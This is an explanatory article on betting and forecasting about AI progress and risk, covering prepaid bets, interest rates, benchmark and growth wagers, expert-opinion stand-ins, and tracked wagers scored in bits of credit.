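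The problem is worse when the stake is small. If Colbourn valued the attention at €2,000, his threshold at r = 5% would fall from 40% to 28%. Yudkowsky received only $100, so about $6 worth of attention or amusement was enough to bring his threshold to zero. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them against the Go program AlphaGo, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky asked for the new bet to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He wrote in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about when the world would end.

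### When the future is too good

Prepayment also works when money might lose its value because AI has made everyone rich. If Ruth expects such abundance by 2030, Owen pays her now, and she repays him only if it hasn't arrived by then. The break-even formula is unchanged, because neither has to decide what a dollar would be worth if abundance arrived.

Possible abundance is a bigger problem for a prepaid bet on catastrophe, because Owen is repaid only if the world survives. Suppose he is certain it will survive but gives abundance a 50% chance, and a dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to him. A repaid dollar is worth 55 cents to him on average. With r at 5% over 13 years, he needs Ruth to promise 3.43 times his money instead of 1.89. If she expects dollars to keep their value, she will accept only if her credence in catastrophe is above 45%. If she agrees with him about abundance,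 repaying will also hurt her less, and they can still make a bet.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* describes why it is hard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, to bet on its prediction that technology will have an extreme effect on humanity, good or bad. In such futures, the bettors or the currency may have disappeared or changed beyond recognition. The post suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event, and mentions Hanson's idea of a market in tickets to a survival shelter. A related way around the problem is to bet on nearer-term indicators of AI progress.

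### Interest rates as a bet by the whole market

A government that issues a 30-year bond receives money now and repays it only if the world survives, so anyone who buys the bond is in Owen's position. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to ask whether financial markets expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth or endanger human survival. They argue that, on the standard theory of asset prices, expecting either outcome would raise long-term real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer later want to spend more now, and people who may not be alive later have less reason to save, so in both cases borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract a loan.

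A simple version of the theory shows the size of the effect. Suppose savers require 1% a year for waiting, and an extra dollar's value to them is inversely proportional to their spending. If spending grows at a rate g and the yearly chance of extinction is h, the real interest rate r satisfies

1 + r = 1.01(1 + g)/(1 − h).

With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3.0%. A 5% chance of extinction in the coming year raises the one-year rate to 8.4%. Certain growth of 30%, with no risk of extinction, raises it to 31%. If savers saw a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, the 30-year rate would be about 5.4%, 2.4 percentage points higher than without the risk.

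In an earlier forum version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Critics of this argument doubt that markets would correct such a mistake about extinction. A trader who knows that everyone will die in 2030 has good reason to stop saving for retirement, but this knowledge doesn't give her a profitable trade. She can bet that interest rates will rise, but she profits only if other people come to share her fears while there is still time to spend the money. A few well-informed traders can correct an ordinary price because being right makes them richer. In this case, the interest rate would move only if a large share of savers changed their own plans.

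The case of rapid growth doesn't have this defect, since the trader lives to collect. Decker (2025) objects to it on other grounds in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI makes it possible to buy things that no amount of money can buy today, an extra dollar might be worth more in the future, and people would save more. In the example with 2% growth and no extinction risk, an improvement that made each future dollar 5% more valuable would lower the interest rate from 3.0% to about −1.9%. Low rates would then be compatible with traders expecting AI to do very well.

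Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives another reason for interest rates to rise. In his model, automation transfers workers' income to whoever controls the AI systems, and households that are richer when the technology arrives control more of them. Households therefore compete to build up wealth before then, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence that savers don't expect transformative AI soon. But high rates would be weaker evidence that people expect catastrophe, because they would also reflect competition for a share of a future in which people survive.

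Hanson had raised this difficulty in 2007 against an early prepaid bet that Yudkowsky proposed, with yearly payments in gold. He argued that the price in such a market would just be an interest rate, which reflects both how much people prefer to have things sooner and whether they believe they will ever have to pay. Yudkowsky later conceded the point. In the example above, a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years would raise the 30-year rate by 2.4 points, but so would expecting spending to grow by 4.4% a year instead of 2%.

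## Stand-in questions and how public AI bets were settled

Ruth and Owen may never agree on whether a company trained a model without any human researchers. They could instead bet on whether an AI system will pass a published test of research skill by the end of 2030. This is a stand-in question, one that the bettors can settle and that they use in place of the question they care about.

A bet on the test reveals at most a credence about the test, which can be very different from a credence about the original claim. Suppose Ruth's credence in the claim is 20%. She gives a system a 90% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, so by the law of total probability her credence in a pass is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 58%. Owen also gives the claim 20% and agrees about the 90%, but he thinks the test is harder and gives a system only a 20% chance of passing if the claim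 is false. His credence in a pass is therefore 34%. Ruth and Owen would both willingly bet against each other at 46 cents for a $1 payout on a pass, even though they agree about the claim.

An observer who learns that Ruth's credence in a pass is 58% can work out her credence in the claim only by guessing how likely she thinks a pass is if the claim is false. A guess of 50% gives the right answer, 20%, but a guess of 45% gives 29% and one of 55% gives 9%. The test result doesn't settle much either. If a system passes, Ruth's credence in the claim rises from 20% to 31%, and if none does, it falls to 5%.

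### Benchmarks and a bet conceded early

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for testing AI models, are attractive stand-ins because anyone can look up the scores. In April 2022, a post on LessWrong claimed there was more than a 30% chance that AI systems were three to seven years from being extremely dangerous. Barnett and Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* by offering to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven events would happen. They offered even odds on this being true by the start of 2026. If the deadline was the start of 2030, anyone who bet against them had to risk $3 to win $1.

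Four of the events were test results:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under criteria that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had written for a forecast of his own

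The others were a training run costing $1 billion or using more than 10³⁰ calculations, a robot that could handle the dishes as fast as a person, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett said he thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, though some readers took the offer as a confident dismissal of short timelines. He and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning that bet to break even. One critic pointed out that the offer didn't contradict the original post. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance would need to give the stand-in more than a 75% chance to take the 2030 bet.

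The long wait also discouraged people. If Helm-Burger had set his stake aside, winning would have turned $1,500 into $2,000 over nearly eight years, a return of about 3.8% a year. A commenter noted that an index fund would probably do better. For this reason, Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

Within months, a new model did far better on MATH than earlier ones. Barnett then looked through the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded both bets in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded them that December, two years before the first deadline.

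In a later review of the seven events, Barnett stood by his doubts about the robot but wrote that he was shocked at the poor reasoning behind almost all the others. He noted that programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct, that many human drivers cover more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime, and that a billion-dollar training run was only a few years away on the existing trend in computing.

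Losing the bet changed his view of the stand-in question more than his view of the future. Over two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047. When a reader argued that he should now accept the original three-to-seven-year claim, he replied that regulation or war could delay such a transformation long after impressive software existed. A stand-in can also fail in the opposite direction, because an AI might become dangerous without ever passing a test such as stacking plates.

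Even these detailed terms left room for dispute. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% on each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, so the average didn't show whether GPT-4 had met the condition. One reader asked whether the robot or the dishwasher had to wash the dishes. Another wanted to void the bet if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down, but couldn't decide whether OpenAI's months of testing before releasing GPT-4 counted as a slowdown.

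### Leaving the result to a judge

Bettors can avoid some of these disputes by naming a judge, but the judge's standards then matter too. *AI Bet!* sets out the terms of a bet that Bryan Caplan made with Barnett in January 2023. Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on one of his labor economics midterms, and thought that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects and grade its answers as he would a student's. If it gets an A on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500, which Barnett paid in advance.

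These stakes are less even than they look, because Barnett gives up the use of his money for six years. If he could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, he would have to be 67% confident of winning to break even. This figure ignores inflation and assumes that he gets his own $500 back if he wins, which the terms don't state. He also bears the risk of disaster, because Caplan's heirs keep the money if death or incapacity prevents either man from complying.

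Caplan grades the exams that decide his own bet. To guard against unfairness, Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another agreed economist, who may replace a flawed exam with an earlier one. If the economist excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

Three months later, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, GPT-4 earned 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. That would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett graded it separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and reached the same result, but he wasn't yet sure that the model could win him the bet. Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had been lucky or had seen the answers in training, so in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) he tried an exam from a different course. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, and students needed 50 for an A. These two results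 favor Barnett, but the bet requires six exams and isn't due to be settled until 2029.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that within three years an image model, given ten attempts per scene, would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. He prematurely claimed victory after three months with pictures from Google's Imagen, but readers disputed the details, and he agreed to wait. In 2025 an OpenAI model drew all five scenes, and he claimed victory again.

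The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet at the end of 2024 that depends even more on judgement. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. Counting only the money, Brundage would have to be 91% confident that AI will succeed to expect to break even. The tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

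### Economic indicators

National statistics are closer than exam scores to what most people mean by a transformed world, and neither side of a bet controls them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet made that August, in which the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The stakes imply a 20% probability of that happening.

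The contract compares output per person in each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a slump doesn't count as explosive growth. If output per person fell from 100 to 88 and then rebounded to 102 a year later, a comparison with the year before would show growth of 16%. Under the contract's rule, growth would be only 2%, because the earlier peak was 100.

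The bettors also specified that only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. They adjusted the stakes for inflation but are relying on their reputations instead of setting money aside, and they haven't yet chosen the arbiter for disputes.

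The stand-in question could still resolve differently from the real one. New regulations could hold growth below 15% even if AI could do most work, and a catastrophe could come before any boom. Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks partly because of the second possibility. They expected people who fear a sudden AI takeover to predict high test scores before the takeover, even if they predicted almost no effect on the economy.

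Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who suspects AI will change the world economy dramatically for better or worse, uses vaguer terms to narrow this gap. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if any of several conditions is plausibly true of at least one year by the end of 2044. One is that world output has reached at least four times an earlier level, "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan, who stands to win $1,000, decides what is plausible. Bettors who trust each other can use such terms to correct for defects in the official figures, but strangers would probably want a judge with no money at stake.

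Other sceptics have offered to bet on whichever indicator an opponent prefers. A commenter on *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* proposed bets of up to $10,000 on AI's effects on unemployment, growth, energy use or global catastrophes.

### Policies that might prevent a catastrophe

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could bet on a policy that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on large data centers. If the moratorium passes, she is more likely to be alive to spend her winnings, so she doesn't need to ask anyone to pay her in advance.

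We still can't tell from the price how worried Ruth is. Suppose she gives the moratorium a 20% chance of passing, and thinks she has a 95% chance of living to spend the money if it passes and a 60% chance if it fails. A dollar is then worth 1.58 times as much to her if the moratorium passes as if it fails, and by the formula for the value of the prize she will pay up to 28 cents for a $1 ticket. Owen, who has no fear of AI and also gives the moratorium 20%, will sell her one at 25 cents. But someone who is just as unafraid as Owen and gives the moratorium 28% would also pay up to 28 cents.

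If Ruth wants money mainly to reduce the danger from AI, she may value her winnings less when the moratorium passes, because its passage achieves her most urgent aim. In that case, she would pay less than 20 cents for a ticket. Large bets would also give ticket sellers a reason to lobby against the policy.

### Betting on what experts will think

In *Tricky Bets and Truth-Tracking Fields*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed using future expert opinion as the stand-in. Someone had asked him what he expected to observe if he was right about a dispute in quantum physics, where the rival theories make the same predictions. He answered that more physicists would share his view in 20 years. If both bettors think a field moves towards the truth, they can bet on how expert opinion in it will change.

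*Tricky Bets and Truth-Tracking Fields* applies the idea to whether smarter-than-human AI is possible. Building such an AI could make the winnings pointless, but experts might change their minds well before then. If no survey exists, the bettors could wait 20 years and ask a random sample of experts how common the view is and how common it used to be. Muehlhauser doubted that this would work in philosophy, where opinion sometimes seems to shift without converging.

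Several readers found problems. Experts asked in 2035 about opinion in 2015 may misremember it, especially if the losing theory has since disappeared from the textbooks. Asking them in 2015 would be better. Opinion can also swing for a few years. One reader said that few physicists had believed anything was detectable at the edge of a black hole, that the share jumped after some influential papers, and that he expected it to fall again. Muehlhauser suggested polling at 15, 20 and 25 years, which would help with a brief fashion but not with an error that lasts for decades.

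Another objection was that experts may be repeating what they have heard from each other. If nobody has ever seen the emperor, asking a thousand honest peasants how long his nose is doesn't help. This problem is worse for AI catastrophe than for a measurable property of AI models, because no expert has observed an AI catastrophe.

*AI Magazine*, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence publishes, has used a similar method in a column that arranges bets between researchers. In *Betting on bets*, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker explain that they settle a bet by counting how many papers at major AI conferences support each side. Papers are a permanent record, so nobody has to rely on memory. But Welty and colleagues complain that AI researchers publish almost only positive results. If so, a count of papers will favor whichever side predicted that a method would work.

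### Choosing questions that would change someone's mind

A better stand-in would be one whose answer bears strongly on the real question, which the logarithmic scoring rule can measure. Ruth's credence in a catastrophe is 9%, so if she states it honestly, her expected score is 0.09 ln 0.09 + 0.91 ln 0.91, or about −0.303. If she could first learn whether AGI will arrive by 2030, her credence would move to 15% or 5%, and her expected score would improve to −0.288. If she knew for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, her score would be 0. Learning the answer to the AGI question would therefore remove, on average, 4.7% of her uncertainty about the catastrophe.

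This measure weights the size of each possible change by its probability. If an event had a 1% chance of happening but would raise Ruth's credence to 60%, asking about it would remove only 2.7% of her uncertainty.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the measure to search for good questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events, what would change their estimates of the risk. They used the interviews to write 75 questions with detailed rules for settling them. They arranged the events in trees, with conditional probabilities along the branches, and eight superforecasters rated a selection.

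| Question | Average share of superforecasters' uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or free movement by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Will a computer pass the Turing test under the terms of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet? | 0.27% |

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made the bet in the last row. It is one of the best-known public bets on AI, but the superforecasters thought they would learn almost nothing about extinction from its result. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones that McCaslin and colleagues took from forecasting sites.

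The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sites, whose users choose questions for their own interest. With so few raters, one strong opinion could also lift a question to the top, as happened with the second question in the table. A quick screening can evidently reject the best candidate. The first question failed an initial screening in which the superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and McCaslin and colleagues restored it only later.

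How informative a question is also depends on who is forecasting. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the 11 experts who rated questions put it at about 17%. If AI systems cut many people off from money or voting, the superforecasters would raise their estimate 13-fold, while the experts would nearly double theirs.

A question can therefore matter a lot to one side of a dispute and do little to resolve it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week attempt in 2023 to find questions that would resolve the dispute over AI risk. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read the same background material, argued online and by video, and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. Neither side moved much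 towards the other. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The participants' answers implied that settling this question would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by 1.2 points, or about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability did worse, which is discouraging for the bets on benchmarks and growth. The question of whether their peers would change their minds was highly informative for both groups, which gives Muehlhauser's idea some support.

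Better questions may exist, and the institute has invited people to find them. Metaculus, a forecasting site, now hosts *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series where anyone can forecast extinction by 2100 together with four of the most informative earlier events. But *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who disagree often divide the world up differently, so any list of shared questions may leave out ideas that one of them reasons with.

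### Who has been right so far

The table compares six public AI bets, which differ widely in their odds and deadlines.

| Bettors | Stand-in for | Stakes | Result or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu against two takers | Short timelines | $500 against $500, and $500 against $1,500 | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Alexander against a reader | Progress in image models | $100 | Alexander claimed victory in 2025 |
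| Brundage against Marcus | Human-level ability | $20,000 against $2,000 | End of 2027 |
| Barnett against Caplan | AI living up to its promise | $500 against $500 | January 2029 |
| MacAskill and others against Moll and Ho | Explosive growth | $60,000 against $240,000 | Early 2034 at the latest |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | A transformed economy | $1,000 against $5,000 | End of 2044 |

Both finished bets in the table went to the side that expected faster progress. This is evidence that sceptics underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests, and Barnett agrees that he did. But counting finished bets is a biased way to judge who is right about AI, because someone who bets that an event will happen can win as soon as it does, while the other side usually has to wait for the deadline. If 100 ten-year bets are made on events that each have a 50% chance of happening and are equally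 likely to happen in any year, about 20 bets will be over after four years. The optimists about AI progress will have won all of those, although they will end up winning only about half of the 100.

The bets also overlap. Barnett and Besiroglu's two contracts covered the same seven events, so if two of those events happened before 2026, they would lose both bets. Suppose one forecaster gave each of five benchmarks a 60% chance of being beaten, another gave each 30%, and all five were beaten. If the benchmarks are independent, that outcome was 32 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's. It was only twice as likely if growth in computing power means that either all five are beaten or none are.

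Losing at long odds is even weaker evidence of poor judgement. The economist Tyler Cowen once lost a bet to Caplan about US unemployment, unrelated to AI. A reader of Caplan (2016), *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet*, noted that Cowen needed to see only a 9% chance of winning to accept the bet, and should have expected to lose. Similarly, if growth never reaches 15%, MacAskill's loss will reveal little about his judgement, since his side's odds imply only a 20% chance that it will.

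Researchers could learn more from a larger collection of bets, but they seldom agree to bet. By 2021, after three years of recruiting for their column, Welty and colleagues had published three full bets, and they got all three by persuading people in person. They had also invited anyone to bet against ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, but nobody did. Each bet took several months to write, and writing it often changed what the two sides disagreed about.

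They suggest that researchers are reluctant because one side is bound to be wrong in public, which is unusual in science, and because a bet earns less professional credit than an ordinary paper. They add that researchers learn to test hypotheses but not to find colleagues who truly disagree with them. Welty and colleagues responded by drafting five bets themselves and asking researchers to pick a side. One of the bets is that AI systems will reliably detect deliberately false news stories by 2030.

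## Tracked wagers settled in points or credit

AI bets are hard to arrange mostly because they involve money. Bettors have to set it aside for years, trust the other side to pay, and hope it will still be worth something. In a tracked wager, two people state odds as they would for a bet, but the loser pays no money and the result goes into a record others can read.

Suppose Ruth and Owen disagree about whether an AI system will score at least 90% on a named test of research skill by the end of 2027. They fix the wording of the claim, and before anyone knows the result, Ruth writes down a probability of 60% and Owen writes down 30%. The written odds make it hard for Owen to claim in 2028 that he had always thought it was about even. They ask Priya to be the judge and agree on a void rule for cases where the wager shouldn't count, such as the publisher withdrawing the test. They also keep a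 ledger of every wager, so that Ruth doesn't forget the ones she lost.

### Play money, points and credit

Manifold, a website where anyone can open a prediction market, uses play money. New users get 1,000 units and bet against other users at the market price. A user's balance depends on how well they trade, how often they trade and how much they stake, so two people who assign the same probabilities can end up with very different balances.

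Ruth and Owen could instead award themselves points under a scoring rule. With the Brier rule, Ruth's 60% forecast earns her 0.84 points if an AI system passes the test and 0.64 if none does. She doesn't need an opponent, because her score depends only on her forecast and the result.

Epistemic credit is the extra weight a person's judgement deserves when they gave the actual outcome a higher probability than a rival did, so it requires two people. Ruth gave a pass twice the probability that Owen did. If it happens, an observer who had trusted them equally has some reason to give Ruth's judgement twice as much weight as Owen's.

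### Imagined bets

People can also imagine a bet to work out what probability to write down. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, describes how people hesitate when offered a bet on a claim they have just called likely. It suggests then asking whether they mean 60%, 70% or 80%.

The equivalent-bet test measures that hesitation. *How to Measure Anything*, a LessWrong summary of a book by the consultant Douglas Hubbard, explains how he teaches it to clients. Someone names a range of years that they are 90% sure includes the year Newton published his law of gravitation. They then imagine choosing between two ways to win $1,000. One pays if the true year falls in their range, and the other pays if a spinning dial lands on a slice that covers 90% of the dial. If they prefer the dial, they are less than 90% sure of their range and should widen it until they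 have no preference. Such overconfidence is common, and in some studies people's 90% ranges contained the true value only half the time. According to the summary, research suggests that even pretend bets improve calibration.

The test also works for a single event. In a short program posted under *Is there a good web app for doing the equivalent bet test*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a demon offers the user a palace full of riches. The user chooses between winning it if the European Union still exists in 2100 and winning it if a ten-sided die rolls low enough. In the sample run, the user prefers the EU bet when the die gives a 70% chance of winning but switches to the die at 80%, so the program reports a credence of 75%.

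As with payment in lottery tickets, a dislike of risk doesn't affect the choice, but the answer is still distorted if the prize's value depends on whether the claim is true. Because the prize is imaginary, Ruth can choose one she would value equally either way, but no such prize exists for claims about human extinction.

### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how AI would develop and looked for a question they could settle within a few years. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students. The claim was that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal there under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI.

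Christiano first thought that an AI winning gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the final probabilities as 8% for himself and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit". Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could get more credit by naming a higher probability in advance, but would lose more if no AI won. Yudkowsky didn't raise his figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%, which meant Christiano would get one eighth of a bit if no AI won.

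He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in AI abilities, from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would not change either probability.

The post led to an argument about how much the credit was worth. Christiano had originally written that if people gave him and Yudkowsky equal weight before the result, they should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if Yudkowsky lost. A commenter thought this was far too strong and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano replied that his numbers were right if an observer knew nothing about two experts except their forecasts. But he agreed that people had other evidence about both men, that each had thought about the question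 for only a few hours, and that someone with a good view of AI in general might not have a good view of the IMO. He moved the weights to a footnote and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had not appointed an outside judge, and their wording differed slightly. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano required an AI built before the International Math Olympiad. On Manifold's market about the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders disputed whether a new model that solved the 2024 problems would count. Christiano answered that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the two of them to work out how the wager had settled.

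Shortly before the contest, Christiano published rules on the same market's page. The system had to finish each day's three problems within 4.5 hours, and only complete solutions counted. A company couldn't make a hundred separate attempts and report the best one. If the company didn't disclose how long the system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from enormous computing power, he would assume the system had taken too long. If the grading was too uncertain to decide the result, he would settle at his own probability that the answers deserved gold. If that probability had been 70%, Yudkowsky would presumably have received about 0.66 bits.

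The market had reached 85% at one point but stood at 45% just before the contest. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced five complete solutions and a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the IMO's president confirming Google's score. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its answers. A commenter on Christiano's original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

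*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* nevertheless calls the result less than clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved problem 6. He had separately put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so neither of them gained or lost credit. If Yudkowsky had said 10%, he would have given back about 0.09 bits.

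The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that with extra time, hints, or a choice among several attempts, students who might not otherwise win bronze can reliably win gold. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems, which Christiano's rules didn't forbid.

A different judge could have produced a different result. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* was a real-money market on almost the same headline claim, but it relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and another AI mathematics prize to declare a winner. In its latest listed trades, a ticket that would pay $1 for "yes" cost a tenth of a cent.

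### Where the one bit comes from

Before the contest, an observer who trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally could have averaged their figures and put the chance of gold at 12%. Treat each man's figure as a hypothesis about the true chance, with a weight of one half. By Bayes' theorem, a gold medal changes Yudkowsky's weight to

0.5 × 0.16/0.12 = 2/3,

and Christiano's to 1/3. The ratio of their weights has gone from 1 to 2, because the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure. If no AI had won, the ratio would have moved the other way by 0.92/0.84, or about 1.095.

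Credit in bits is the base-2 logarithm of these ratios:

- if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit
- if none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about one eighth

One bit therefore doubles one forecaster's weight relative to the other's. If the wagers are independent, the ratios multiply, so the bits add up. Two wins like Yudkowsky's would give him four times Christiano's weight.

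Betting with play money gives the same numbers. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 units and follows the Kelly rule, dividing his money between the two outcomes in proportion to how probable he thinks they are. At a price of 0.12 units for a ticket that pays 1 unit if an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky buys about 379 tickets from Christiano for 45 units. If an AI wins, Yudkowsky finishes with 1,333 units and Christiano with 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. If no AI wins, Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky 955, a ratio of 1.095 to 1.

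The credit is also the difference between the two men's scores under the logarithmic rule, in base 2. Because that rule is proper, Yudkowsky couldn't expect to gain by exaggerating. If he believed the chance was 16% but said 30%, he would gain 1.91 bits if an AI won and lose 0.39 if none did. By his own estimate, he would lose 0.03 bits on average, whereas he would gain 0.05 by saying 16%.

The critic's smaller factors make sense if observers care about something broader than the IMO. Suppose they want to know whose general picture of AI is better, and they think the person with the better picture had only a 55% chance of giving the better figure for this contest. The chance of gold is then 0.55 × 16% + 0.45 × 8% = 12.4% if Yudkowsky has the better picture, and 11.6% if Christiano does. A gold medal therefore multiplies Yudkowsky's relative weight by 12.4/11.6, or about 1.07, instead of 2.

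The credit a forecaster earns also depends on whom they bet against. Yudkowsky won the wager even though he gave an AI only a 16% chance of winning gold. One commenter on Christiano's post had put the chance at 30%, and would have earned 0.9 bits against Yudkowsky and 1.9 bits against Christiano.

### A short ledger

By the start of 2028, Ruth and Owen might have a ledger like this one, where positive numbers are credit to Ruth and negative numbers are credit to Owen.

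| Claim about 2027 | Ruth | Owen | Result | Credit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system scores 90% on the research test | 60% | 30% | True | +1.00 |
| A named company releases its next large model by June | 80% | 90% | True | −0.17 |
| Congress requires outside safety tests | 25% | 10% | False | −0.26 |
| If Congress requires them, a company delays a release | 70% | 40% | Void | 0 |
| US unemployment passes 6% | 20% | 5% | False | −0.25 |
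| Total | | | | +0.32 |

Owen did better on three of the four settled wagers, but Ruth leads overall because the result favored her on the wager where they disagreed most. Her lead of 0.32 bits corresponds to a factor of 1.25, so an observer who initially trusted them equally should now give her 25% more weight than Owen. Under the Brier rule, she scores 3.70 points on the same four wagers and he scores 3.49.

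The fourth wager is conditional, and it doesn't count because Congress didn't act. The void rule has to make this explicit. If Priya had marked the claim false because no company delayed a release, Ruth would have lost log₂(0.60/0.30) = 1 bit, and Owen would be ahead by 0.68 bits. The ledger should still include the void line so readers can see that the two disagreed about what safety tests would do, and that no evidence has come in.

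Because credit follows the logarithmic rule, one forecast of 0% for something that happens would outweigh everything else in the ledger. Ruth and Owen could avoid this by agreeing to keep their forecasts between 1% and 99%.

### How many wagers it takes

Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right. On average, a wager like his then earns him

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits.

Evidence that favors one forecaster over another by 20 to 1 amounts to log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. He would need about 87 independent wagers of the same kind to build up that much on average. If Christiano's 8% was right instead, Christiano would need about 106, because he would gain 0.04 bits per wager. At one wager a month, either would take more than seven years.

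Even then, luck could make the result misleading. With 87 wagers and a true probability of 16%, about 14 of the claims should come true, but any number from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. There is about a one in six chance that 10 or fewer would come true, which would put Christiano ahead in the ledger even though his figure was wrong.

The number of wagers depends strongly on how far apart the two forecasters are.

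| Correct probability | Rival's probability | Average credit per wager | Wagers needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0.03 bits | about 150 |
| 16% | 8% | 0.05 bits | about 87 |
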